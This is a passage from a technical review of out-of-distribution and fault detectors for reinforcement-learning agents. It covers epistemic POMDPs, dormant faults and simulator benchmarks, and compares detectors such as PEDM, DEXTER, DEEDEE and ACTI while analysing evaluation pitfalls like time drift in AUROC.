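Even when an observation contains the full state, an agent may not know enough to interpret it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been better.

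Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal model, the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. Given the training data D, several environments M could be the true one, each with posterior probability P(M | D). Each episode uses one M drawn from this distribution and fixed throughout. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. If the true environment comes from the assumed prior distribution, any policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this model.

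The best policy in the epistemic POMDP generally needs memory, because everything that has happened so far in the episode is evidence about M. Their simplest experiment is an image classification task in which the agent guesses the label of one picture until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give the same answer every time, so it never corrected a wrong first guess.

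Suppose the training data leave three possible labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that remembers its guesses can try the labels from most to least likely, and makes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. The best agent without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and makes 1.7 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the most likely label is wrong in 40% of episodes and never finishes them.

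A detector of changed dynamics also has to infer M, and like the agent without memory, it can't do so from s if s carries no information about M. Per-input detectors may still work in some unfamiliar environments. For example, if a new zoo map looks unlike any training map, a per-input detector could flag it before the robot moves. But it could not tell whether the robot had misread the map, which becomes obvious when the robot opens the wrong enclosure.

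The model is also limited because it assumes that the prior covers the true environment, and a fault that nobody imagined may have no probability under that prior. An alarm may also be unnecessary if one policy is best in every environment consistent with the data, because the agent then doesn't need to know which one it is in. This condition is hard to relax, since Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is best in many but not all of the possible environments can still do badly on average.

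Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, extend the same idea to changes in the environment. Their planner keeps a belief b(s, d) about both the hidden state s and the version d of the environment that it is in. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′, d) ∝ O_d(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P_d(s′ | s, a) · b(s, d),

where P_d and O_d are the dynamics and the observation probabilities in version d. The total belief in versions other than the training one could serve as the score of a sequence detector, with a memory that is as long as the evidence requires. The builder has to list the possible versions first. The framework can also help the planner choose actions that identify which part of the environment has changed.

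### Faults that no passive detector can find

In the staircase example, the robot's brakes weakened at step 20, but the first prediction error appeared only after the robot had started to brake. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, prove a general version of this. For a given starting state, the probability of a run is a product of factors

π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

one for each step. If the policy never reaches a state and action for which the fault changes P, every factor is the same with and without the fault. All statistics of the run then have the same distribution, including its rewards and prediction errors, so unlimited memory doesn't help. They call such a change dormant. In their example, a fault multiplies the strength of one motor by a number g between 0 and 1, and the current policy never uses that motor. Because g times 0 is 0, nothing changes until a later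 task needs the motor.

The remedy is to test the motor deliberately. The method runs short probing movements and compares each response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor with a known fault. Suppose a pulse should turn a wrist joint by 10 degrees if its motor is healthy and by 5 degrees if the motor is at half strength. If the joint turns by 6 degrees, the response is 4/5 of the way from the healthy prediction to the faulty one, which puts the motor at about 60% strength. The method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed and that the builder can predict what its failure would look like, so it is closer to a diagnostic check than to open-ended novelty detection. Probing also takes time, and some tests, such as tapping a car's brakes in traffic, may not be safe.

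### How far real faults are from the extreme case

A change in dynamics leaves the distribution of single observations exactly the same only under special conditions. The two-state chain treats A and B alike, gravity changes only the speed of the ball's fall, and the hovering drone's controller cancels a steady wind completely. Other faults change the distribution, though sometimes only slightly. If the faulty two-state chain stays with probability 0.1 in A but 0.2 in B, it spends 47% of its time in A instead of 50%. A per-input detector can then reach an AUROC of at most 0.53. Each state adds 0.0017 nats of evidence on average, while each pair of consecutive states adds 1.5, about 900 times as much.

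Other faults change single observations a lot. The drone with overactive motors and the drone with a two-step delay both reach positions they never visit in clean runs, so a detector can flag them from a single position.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is also evidence that the distribution of single observations has shifted, because otherwise every per-input detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The impossibility argument therefore can't explain such a result, and a different score on the same single observations might detect the change.

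In theory, therefore, a per-input detector can lose anything from almost nothing to everything, depending on the fault, the policy and the score. How much it loses in practice has to be measured.

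## Simulator tests with injected faults, 2019 to 2025

Most measurements of novelty detectors on agents come from simulators, where a researcher can strengthen gravity or freeze a sensor at a chosen step and so knows exactly which steps are faulty. Nearly all the studies from 2019 to 2025 follow the same procedure:

1. Train a policy in the unmodified simulator.
2. Fit a detector to recorded runs of that policy, or take a score directly from the agent's own network.
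3. Run the policy again with a fault, which begins either at the start of the episode or at a random step and lasts to the end.
4. Score every step, label it clean or faulty, and compute AUROC.

### Scores from the agent's own network

The earliest detectors closely resembled the maximum softmax probability. In value-based reinforcement learning, a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring in the current state. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a network ten output heads, which tend to agree on states from training and disagree elsewhere, and used the variance of their estimates as the novelty score. This is UBOOD, the per-input detector that performed below chance on one set of changed physical parameters when Prashant and colleagues tested it in 2025.

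The original tests changed the layout of the task but not its dynamics. In a small grid of two rooms, the agent trained with its start in the left five columns and its goal in the right five, and each test variant moved both ranges one column further towards the other side. In a spacecraft-landing task, the tests moved the landing pad. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of novelties caught. On the grid, the ten-headed networks scored from 0.67 on the mildest variant to 0.96 on a much stronger one. A detector that always raises an alarm also scores 0.67 if half the samples are novel. The mildest variant was only slightly novel, since about 64% of its episodes had a start column and a goal column that also occurred in training.

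In the landing task, the best score was 0.90, on the variant with the pad furthest from its training position. The observation included the pad's horizontal coordinate, which lay between 2 and 5 in training and between 7 and 10 in that variant, so a check on that coordinate alone would have made no mistakes. A version that measured uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, never exceeded 0.48 on this task. All versions set the threshold at the average training score plus one standard deviation, which gives a false-alarm rate of 16% per step if the scores are Gaussian.

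Policy entropy is a similar score for agents that choose actions at random with learned probabilities π(a | s):

H(s) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s).

Policy entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, expected training to lower the entropy in familiar states, so that high entropy would indicate a new state. They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, which the agent sees as small colour images. Each agent trained on four levels, and images from other levels counted as novel. Only 8 of 40 agents learned to play well enough for the test.

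The fully trained policy's entropy had a median AUROC of 0.63. Three general-purpose detectors fitted to the images scored higher, an autoencoder at 0.65 and two detectors that use generative adversarial networks at 0.65 and 0.69. Entropy worked best, at 0.74, when it came from the policy after the first of its 150 updates, before the agent had learned much. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features and later keeps only those that help it play. Another possible explanation is that a well-trained policy is confident on new levels too.

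The game's dynamics did not change in this test, and the novelty was visible in the images, so hidden changes in the dynamics cannot explain the borrowed detectors' weak results. New levels look much like old ones, and detectors also do poorly on such near novelty in image classification, as the ImageNet-1K results showed.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two simulated control tasks. For the cart and pole, they varied gravity, masses, pole length and motor force from a tenth to ten times the normal value. For a pendulum, the range was a twentieth to twenty times. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images instead. The detectors were per-input uncertainty scores from dropout, DropConnect (which switches off individual connections instead of whole units) and ensembles of separately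 trained networks.

Two choices inflate the headline figures. The scores cover only variants in which the trained agent failed, and an agent that has lost control tends to visit strange states. The main tables also give the best of five trials, and the averages in the appendix are lower.

| Task and change | Detector | Best trial | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.88 |
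| Cart and pole, gravity eight times normal | DropConnect | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Cart and pole, gravity ten times normal | Ensemble | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Pendulum, gravity five times normal | Dropout | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Pendulum, length a tenth of normal | Ensemble | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Pong, motion blur | Ensemble | 0.91 | 0.90 |

No detector averaged more than 0.69 on any pendulum variant, probably because a pendulum passes through a wide range of angles and speeds even in clean runs, so changed gravity produces few unfamiliar states. The detectors' scores also varied within clean episodes. With dropout, uncertainty on the normal pendulum often rose above the alarm threshold mid-episode.

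Even on Pong, where a single image shows the change, more severe corruption was not always easier to detect. The ensemble's average AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.83 as Gaussian noise increased, but fell from 0.90 to 0.83 as blur increased and from 0.82 to 0.63 as the image became more pixelated. The pixelation results were identical to three decimals in all five trials, so those trials were probably not independent.

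### Predicting the next observation

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) used a much larger test and introduced the fault during the episode. It covered seven simulated tasks, from the cart and pole, with 4 observed variables, to the four-legged Ant, with 28. Each task had 10,000 clean runs for training the detector and 1,000 runs for each of eight faults. Four faults affected the sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and a slowly growing error. The other four changed the dynamics through wind from either side, different gravity, or altered masses, lengths or motor power.

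The faults were deliberately mild, because a crash is trivial to detect and the aim is to warn the operator before one happens. The average reward on the cart and pole fell from 500 to between 405 and 448, depending on the fault. On Ant it fell from 3,297 to about 2,000.

Danesh and Fern's main detector is a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. It predicts a range of possible values for each observed variable from everything observed so far. The score is the average absolute difference between the predictions of five such networks and the actual observation. The networks can also predict several steps ahead by feeding their own predictions back in as inputs. A longer horizon suits slow faults, but when the detector compares the current observation with a prediction made 20 steps ago, the whole prediction window reflects a fault only about 20 steps after it starts. Horizons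 of 1, 10 and 20 steps gave similar AUROCs on average, and the longer ones helped with slow sensor drift, as expected. Danesh and Fern judged the results clearly better than chance but far from good on most faults.

This detector's predictions use only observations, not actions, so in the earlier drone example it would detect nothing once the controller had cancelled the wind.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, added the action and dropped the memory. They fit five networks to clean runs. Each network takes the current state and action and outputs an average and a variance for every variable of the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network. For a predicted state ŝ and the actual next state s, both with d variables, the error is

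(1/d) Σ_j (ŝ_j − s_j)².

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) combines the 1,000 errors into one score. It predicts only one step ahead because learned models are accurate over short horizons and much worse over long ones.

The tests cover the cart and pole, a running robot called HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, Reacher and Pusher. The faults scale, offset or add noise to the agent's actions, change the mass of its body, or apply an external force to it. Each fault begins at a random step. Haider and colleagues call a fault severe if it worsens the policy's performance and minor if it doesn't, and they argue that a detector should raise an alarm only for severe faults.

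The comparison represents ordinary novelty detection with two density scores, a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. For minor faults, which reduced the policy's reward by at most 1%, a good AUROC by the paper's definition is 0.5, or chance level. The single Gaussian scored 0.27 on the cart and pole, 0.48 on HalfCheetah, 0.23 on Pusher and 0.43 on Reacher. On Pusher, it usually scored steps before the fault as more novel than steps after it, even though the fault hardly affected reward.

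PEDM did much better on severe faults. Nasvytis and colleagues, who later used it as their main baseline, report that it beat the other detectors on almost all the new tests and tied with the recurrent detector on Danesh and Fern's older tests. The recurrent detector was significantly worse on the new tests.

### Noise that is abnormal only over time

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that earlier faults were too easy for one-step prediction to detect. The injected noise was usually independent from step to step, whereas a smudge on a lens distorts every image in much the same way. The fault they introduced keeps the noise and changes only its correlation between steps.

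The policy first trains with independent noise, at a strength that lowers its reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random step in a test episode, the noise switches to one of two autoregressive forms:

Y_t = φ₁Y_{t−1} + ε_t, or Y_t = φ₂Y_{t−2} + ε_t.

In the first, neighbouring noise values resemble each other. In the second, each value resembles the one two steps before it and is independent of its neighbours.

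The tests fall into three families. The simplest replaces the observation with pure noise. The second uses noise to distort the agent's observations, and the third uses it to distort the state before the simulator computes the next step.

The test isolates correlation only if the size of the noise stays the same. If ε_t keeps its variance, the variance of Y_t grows by a factor of 1/(1 − φ²). For φ = 0.95, the value in the illustration, that factor is 10.3, which makes the standard deviation 3.2 times as large. A per-input detector could then reach an AUROC of about 0.81 on pure noise by scoring each reading's distance from zero.

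Nasvytis and colleagues state that the noise magnitude is constant, but they describe no rescaling and name only the software library that generated the noise. Their results suggest that it was constant. On pure independent noise, the best prediction of the next reading is the average, so PEDM's error is essentially the magnitude of the reading. Larger noise would therefore have given PEDM an AUROC of about 0.8 too, but it scored 0.51 and 0.50. If the magnitude was constant, no per-input detector can beat chance on the pure noise, although the study did not test one.

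DEXTER scores the last ten steps together. For each variable, it computes many statistics of the window, such as its minimum, number of peaks and autocorrelation, and passes them to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the clean data at random values. A point that ends up alone after a few splits is unusual. DEXTER averages the anomaly scores over all variables.

A version called DEXTER+C adds the scores up over time. If A_t is the score at step t and Ā the average clean score, the running total is

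S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

and the alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold. This is a form of CUSUM, a classic statistical method for detecting changes. The builder sets the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode. But in the published pseudocode, the total used to set the threshold can fall below zero, while the total used for detection resets to zero. The second total is never smaller than the first, and over a long clean episode it crosses the threshold about twice as often, so the true rate would be nearer 2%.

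The table gives average AUROCs, including results on the faults designed by Haider and colleagues for the cart and pole and for Reacher.

| Test | Number of settings | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 2 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Noisy observations | 18 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Noisy states | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Minor faults from Haider and colleagues | 10 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Severe faults from Haider and colleagues | 10 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

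On pure noise, DEXTER+C took an average of 20 steps to detect correlation between neighbouring steps and 28 to detect correlation at every second step. A cumulative version of PEDM averaged 200 steps, the value recorded when a detector raised no alarm before the episode ended. Two statistical changepoint detectors, designed to find shifts in an average, did fairly well on pure noise (0.77 to 0.79 for the better one) but scored 0.51 to 0.53 on Reacher.

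In Reacher with noisy observations, PEDM scored 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87 at the three noise strengths when the noise was correlated between neighbouring steps. It scored 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 when the noise was correlated at every second step. A one-step model cannot detect this second type of noise because a single transition contains no trace of the correlation.

Why PEDM succeeded in the first case is less clear. Noise that barely changes between steps should make the next reading easier to predict. The study reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a fall in the error would look the same as a rise. However, the errors probably rose, because the cumulative version of PEDM counts only scores above the clean average and it raised the alarm after about 20 steps.

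PEDM beats DEXTER on nine of the ten severe faults, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 1.00. On the cart and pole, its cumulative version detects every severe fault within three steps on average. DEXTER does better on a severe change of body mass on Reacher, where it scores 0.73 and PEDM scores 0.56.

A high AUROC did not always produce a usable alarm. On three severe Reacher faults, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.98, yet its cumulative version needed 192 to 201 steps to raise an alarm. That is about the length of the whole episode, so an operator would have had almost no warning. The faults may have lowered PEDM's prediction errors, which the two-sided AUROC would not show, or the clean runs may have contained errors so large that the threshold was too high to reach.

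### Two features instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, asked how much of DEXTER's machinery is necessary. DEXTER computes 794 features for each variable, and DEEDEE keeps two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. (The abstract calls it an "episode-wise mean", but the method uses a ten-step window.) The other measures how similar the latest reading x_w is to the earlier ones in the window:

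k = s · exp(−D/σ²), where D is the sum of the squared differences between x_w and the earlier readings.

The same kind of isolation forest turns the two features into a score. Training took 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

On the correlated-noise tests for the cart and pole and for Reacher, DEEDEE averaged 0.86 for noisy observations and 0.79 for noisy states, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER. The DEEDEE paper claims that its method beat PEDM in all 24 settings, but its results show PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. On the faults designed by Haider and colleagues, DEEDEE did about as well as DEXTER on Pusher and somewhat worse on Reacher. PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 on four of the five severe Reacher faults, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE.

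Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without a feature for correlation. The arithmetic suggests that both of its features respond to correlation indirectly. If independent noise has standard deviation 1, the mean of ten readings has standard deviation 0.32. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95 and the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.92, because the errors no longer cancel. Noise correlated at every second step gives 0.68. Similarity between neighbouring readings also reduces the average value of D from 18 to about 4.

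A simple average over ten steps is a sequence detector, and it was often enough. With the mean as its only feature, DEEDEE averaged 0.78 on the noisy observations, against 0.62 for PEDM. Much of DEXTER's advantage over one-step prediction on correlated noise seems to come from scoring several steps at once rather than from sophisticated features.

DEEDEE's kernel width σ needed tuning on 100 validation episodes, and the paper doesn't specify whether those episodes contained faults. The paper's figures for DEXTER on Reacher mostly repeat those of Nasvytis and colleagues, but for changes in body mass it gives 0.85 and 0.88 instead of 0.71 and 0.73.

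### Faults chosen by the experimenters

Five of these seven studies introduced a test together with a new detector. DEXTER won on noise that its designers built to defeat one-step prediction, and it lost on nearly all the severe faults that PEDM's designers had chosen. Since real faults include both kinds, neither ranking shows which detector would catch more of them in use.

The size of a fault matters as much as its type. Danesh and Fern excluded faults that made the policy crash, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro kept only changes that made it fail. Haider and colleagues tested small and large faults but left out most sizes in between. A per-input detector will look better in a test where the agent loses control than in one where the policy keeps working.

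The studies also differ in what counts as success on a minor fault. Haider and colleagues consider an alarm unnecessary if the policy performs as before, whereas Nasvytis and colleagues count a high AUROC on the same faults as a success for DEXTER.

### Early steps against late steps

When a fault begins at a random step and lasts until the episode ends, clean steps come mostly from early in episodes and faulty steps mostly from late in them. A detector can then get a good AUROC without responding to the fault.

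Consider a clock that simply outputs the current step number as its novelty score. If all episodes have the same length and the fault is equally likely to begin at any step, a step at fraction x of the way through the episode is faulty with probability x. Faulty steps therefore have density 2x and clean steps have density 2(1 − x). The probability that a random faulty step comes later than a random clean one is

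∫₀¹ 2x · (2x − x²) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

Pooling the steps of all episodes, as Haider and colleagues do, therefore gives the clock an AUROC of 0.83. Danesh and Fern compute AUROC for each run and average the results, which gives the clock a score of 1.

Real detectors contain no clock, but their scores often drift during an episode. A robot arm starts far from its target, moves towards it and stops, so its early observations differ from its late ones even in clean runs. A score that rises during the episode gets part of the clock's advantage. If the score falls instead, its AUROC is below 0.5, which the two-sided convention turns into a good result.

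Some of the published figures fit this explanation. The Gaussian scores 0.23 on minor Pusher faults, close to the 0.17 of a clock running backwards. On HalfCheetah, whose running gait repeats, it scores near chance. The two-sided convention would have turned the 0.23 into 0.77. DEXTER scores between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor faults, across tasks, and lower on most of the severe ones, although a detector that responds to the fault would be expected to score higher on those. On Pusher, DEEDEE scores between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine of the ten faults, both minor and severe. Aljaafari and colleagues infer that many kinds of fault affect an agent's observations in similar ways. A shared trend over the episode would produce the same pattern, and their design cannot rule it out.

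Tests from 2026, including the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing faulty and clean runs at the same time step.

The drift doesn't undermine every result. When episodes have a fixed length, a score that depends only on time can reach at most 0.83 on pooled steps, so PEDM's 0.95 to 0.99 on four severe Reacher faults must come at least partly from the faults. In the pure-noise test, clean readings have the same distribution at every step, so drift can't explain the gap between PEDM's 0.51 and DEXTER's 0.86. The gap reflects the difference between scoring one transition and scoring ten steps.

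## Simulator tests that compare each fault with a matched clean run

Two 2026 studies run every test twice, once with the fault and once without it, and compare the two runs at the same time steps so that a detector can't score well just by tracking elapsed time. Some scores drop sharply as a result. Per-input detectors still do worse than detectors that score transitions, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which faults the test includes.

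### Finding faults in clean runs

Mittag and colleagues measured how far drift alone can raise a detector's score. In their benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench, a trained policy lands a simulated spacecraft in episodes of up to 500 steps, and faults begin at step 166. They took clean runs and labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty. A detector that responds only to faults should get an AUROC of 0.5 on these runs. Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, got 0.812. Five of the other seven detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

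One likely reason is that learned models make larger errors in some phases of an episode, such as when the lander's legs touch the ground. The kernel density score drifted the other way and got 0.376, perhaps because a lander that has settled on its pad stays in a few very common states. Comparing late steps with early ones therefore helps most of these detectors and hurts the density score.

The matched-time comparison takes its normal steps from a clean twin, which is a run with the same policy and random seed but no fault:

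1. Run the policy with a fault that starts at step 166, and score every step.
2. Run the clean twin and score every step of that too.
3. Compare the faulty run's 334 scores from step 166 onwards with the twin's scores from the same 334 steps, and compute AUROC.
4. Average the result over 20 such pairs of runs.

A clock gets exactly 0.5 on this test, because both sets contain the same step numbers. Under the old comparison, Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.901 and PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models, had 0.935. Under the matched-time comparison, Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.539 and PEDM fell to 0.874.

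A simpler correction would subtract a detector's gain on clean runs from its score on faulty ones. For PEDM's average, this gives less than 0.80, well below the matched-time figure. The subtraction corrects too much because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If a fault already makes most faulty steps score higher than clean ones, drift can add little to the AUROC, so little should be subtracted.

Drift can also hide a real effect, and the matched-time comparison doesn't fully prevent this. Mittag and colleagues pool the 334 scores of each run, so a faulty score from step 200 is also compared with a clean score from step 450. Suppose clean scores rise steadily by 10 points over the scored steps and the fault adds 1 point at every step. The pooled AUROC is then only 1 − 0.9²/2, or 0.595. Subtracting the average clean score for each time step first would raise it to 1.

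When a fault changes the physics, the policy reacts and the faulty run soon reaches different states from its clean twin. The AUROC then measures everything that follows from the fault, including that a faulty lander may still be in the air when its twin has landed. Mittag and colleagues intend this, since the consequences of a fault are also evidence of it. A stochastic policy, however, adds differences unrelated to the fault. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which pairs clean and altered runs of robot policies on household tasks, found that a policy's actions were repeatable only if both runs used the same scene and the same random seed for the policy.

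Episode length can mislead in the same way as drift. In many simulated robot tasks, a successful run stops as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to the step limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports one such test, in which successes took a median of 13 replanning steps and failures took 28, and the step count alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000. Four failure detectors scored between 0.836 and 1.000 over whole runs. On the first five replanning steps, which every run reaches, they scored between 0.444 and 0.629, and none was distinguishable from chance. With only 14 failures in 500 runs, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

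*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) found the same problem in recordings of a robot arm that sometimes drops a bowl. The total length of the arm's path identified the defective recordings with an AUROC of 1.000. Cutting every recording to 324 steps lowered the AUROC to 0.500, even though the arm had already let go of the bowl by then in 91% of the defective recordings. A fixed cut can only test early detection. To test late detection, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* compares, at each step, only the runs that are still going. Its late comparisons contain mostly slow successes, which may not be typical.

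### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors against nine faults. The lander's state has eight variables: two for position, two for velocity, tilt, turning speed, and whether each leg touches the ground. Four faults act on the simulator while the policy is flying. The other five are edits to the recording of a clean run, so the policy never reacts to them.

The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, and a run without an alarm counts as 334 steps.

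| Detector | What it scores | Mean matched-time AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | One transition | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | A window of steps | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | The current state | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | The current state and action | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | The current state | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The current state | 0.649 | 109 |
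| Lyapunov divergence | A window of steps | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | The whole episode so far | 0.495 | 146 |

The three per-input detectors rank in the middle. Memory alone doesn't help, since the cumulative sum uses more history than any other detector but performs at chance. It adds up deviations from one fixed clean average, so it probably counts the ordinary phases of a flight as deviations too, and its total grows on the matched clean run as well as on the faulty one.

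The averages hide large differences between faults.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings (recording) | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero (recording) | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time (recording) | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable (recording) | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
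| Observations delayed (recording) | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command stuck (live) | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All changes of state scaled up (live) | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| The same scaling, phased in over 200 steps (live) | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires (live) | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

A per-input detector performs best on two faults, the shifted readings and the stuck engine. The shifted readings lie outside the training data, which these detectors were made to catch. The stuck engine is more surprising, because it is a fault in the machinery. The recording lists the action the policy ordered, not the one the engine carried out, so no detector can compare the two. But the wrong thrust quickly takes the lander to places it never visits in clean runs, much as overactive motors did with the hovering drone. Mittag and colleagues warn that the density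 score detects the fault's consequences but doesn't identify its cause.

Delayed observations are as hard to detect as the theory predicts. While the lander is at rest, the delay leaves no trace because the reading from ten steps ago equals the current one.

The low score on the fault tied to the main engine partly reflects how AUROC counts steps. The fault changes a transition only when the main engine fires. If that happens on a share f of the steps, a detector that recognised every affected transition perfectly and ranked the others at chance would score

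f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

For f = 0.27, this gives 0.635, almost exactly PEDM's result. The benchmark doesn't show that PEDM performed this well on the affected steps, but scores with a low per-step AUROC on an intermittent fault can still provide good evidence over a whole episode, which a detector could use by adding up the scores over time.

These results also depend on the size of the fault. PEDM scores 0.927 when the fault makes every change of state 2.2 times as large as normal, 0.714 at 1.3 times, and 0.608 at 1.15 times.

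### The best ranking and the slowest alarm

PEDM has the highest AUROC in the benchmark and the longest average delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334. It never raised an alarm on the fault tied to the main engine. The reason is its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score on held-out clean data, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile. Many faulty steps score higher than the clean steps they are matched with but lower than the highest-scoring clean step.

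An operator needs a strict threshold to limit false alarms, so PEDM's long delay does not simply reflect a poor choice of threshold. If the held-out data contain 2,500 exchangeable scores, a new clean score exceeds their maximum with probability 1/2,501, or 0.04% per step. That is about one false alarm in every five 500-step clean runs, compared with 25 in each run at the 95th percentile. PEDM's long delay is therefore a better guide than its AUROC to what an operator would get, at least with an alarm rule that uses one score at a time.

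If the threshold were loosened enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, PEDM would also flag 38% of the clean steps at the same times, averaged over the nine faults. The figure is the same for time-series features, 61% for kernel density and 74% for Mahalanobis distance.

A detector can also have a short delay by chance. On the fault tied to the main engine, the cumulative sum gave the earliest alarms, an average of 146 steps after onset, but its AUROC was 0.470, which is worse than chance, and its alarms were false alarms that happened to fall after the onset. On the fault that scales every change of state, time-series features combined a high AUROC of 0.899 with a short average delay of 27 steps.

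### Six environments and ten policies for each

The benchmark's main weakness is that all its results come from one lander and one policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three authors, addresses this by testing fifteen detectors in six environments: the lander, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip upwards (Acrobot), three simulated walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The paper also introduces a new detector called ACTI.

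The tests used ten trained policies per environment, with every detector refitted for each policy. Each policy had 30 clean episodes for fitting, 20 for measuring the normal profile over time, 20 for setting thresholds and 20 for testing. Because steps within a run are correlated, the confidence intervals treat each policy, together with everything fitted to it, as one observation.

They also chose the size of each fault without looking at any detector. For each environment-fault pair, they measured how much the fault changed a run of one trial policy. They then picked five fault levels that produced roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could reach. They dropped a pair if, for example, a stronger setting produced a smaller effect or made the simulator unstable. Of the 54 pairs, 39 passed. The main comparison uses the only four faults that passed in all six environments: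 random noise, readings set to zero, shifted readings and the stuck actuator.

**How ACTI computes its score.** ACTI fits two models to clean runs. The forward model q_f predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reverse model q_r works backwards from the next state and the action to the current state. At each step, the detector takes the difference of the two log-likelihoods:

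i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

Some transitions are hard to predict in both directions, and the difference is supposed to cancel that shared difficulty. The detector then compares i_t with the average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of clean runs at the same time step:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t).

The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps. If i_t follows a Gaussian distribution in clean runs, z averages 0.8. Suppose a mild fault raises it to 1.3. A 5% false-alarm rate on single steps requires a threshold of 1.96, which most faulty steps would not reach. The 20-step average varies much less, so its threshold for the same false-alarm rate is about 1.02 if steps are independent. The average passes that threshold about nine steps after the fault begins.

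The table gives matched-time AUROC on the four common faults, averaged over all five sizes. The delay is averaged over the six environments, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate per step.

| Detector | Acrobot | Humanoid | All six environments | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.696 | 0.666 | 0.715 | 47.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.645 | 0.959 | 0.827 | 53.1 |
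| Autoencoder | 0.780 | 0.939 | 0.861 | 30.7 |
| DEXTER | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| PEDM | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.951 | 0.988 | 0.958 | 11.1 |

Mahalanobis distance does poorly on Acrobot, which has 6 readings, but nearly matches PEDM on Humanoid, which has 45, partly because each reading adds a little evidence. If all readings are independent and Gaussian, and a fault adds noise with half the usual spread of each one, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score is about 0.60 with 6 readings and 0.77 with 45. Kernel density, which works less well in high dimensions, beats Mahalanobis distance on Acrobot and the lander but falls far behind it on all three robots.

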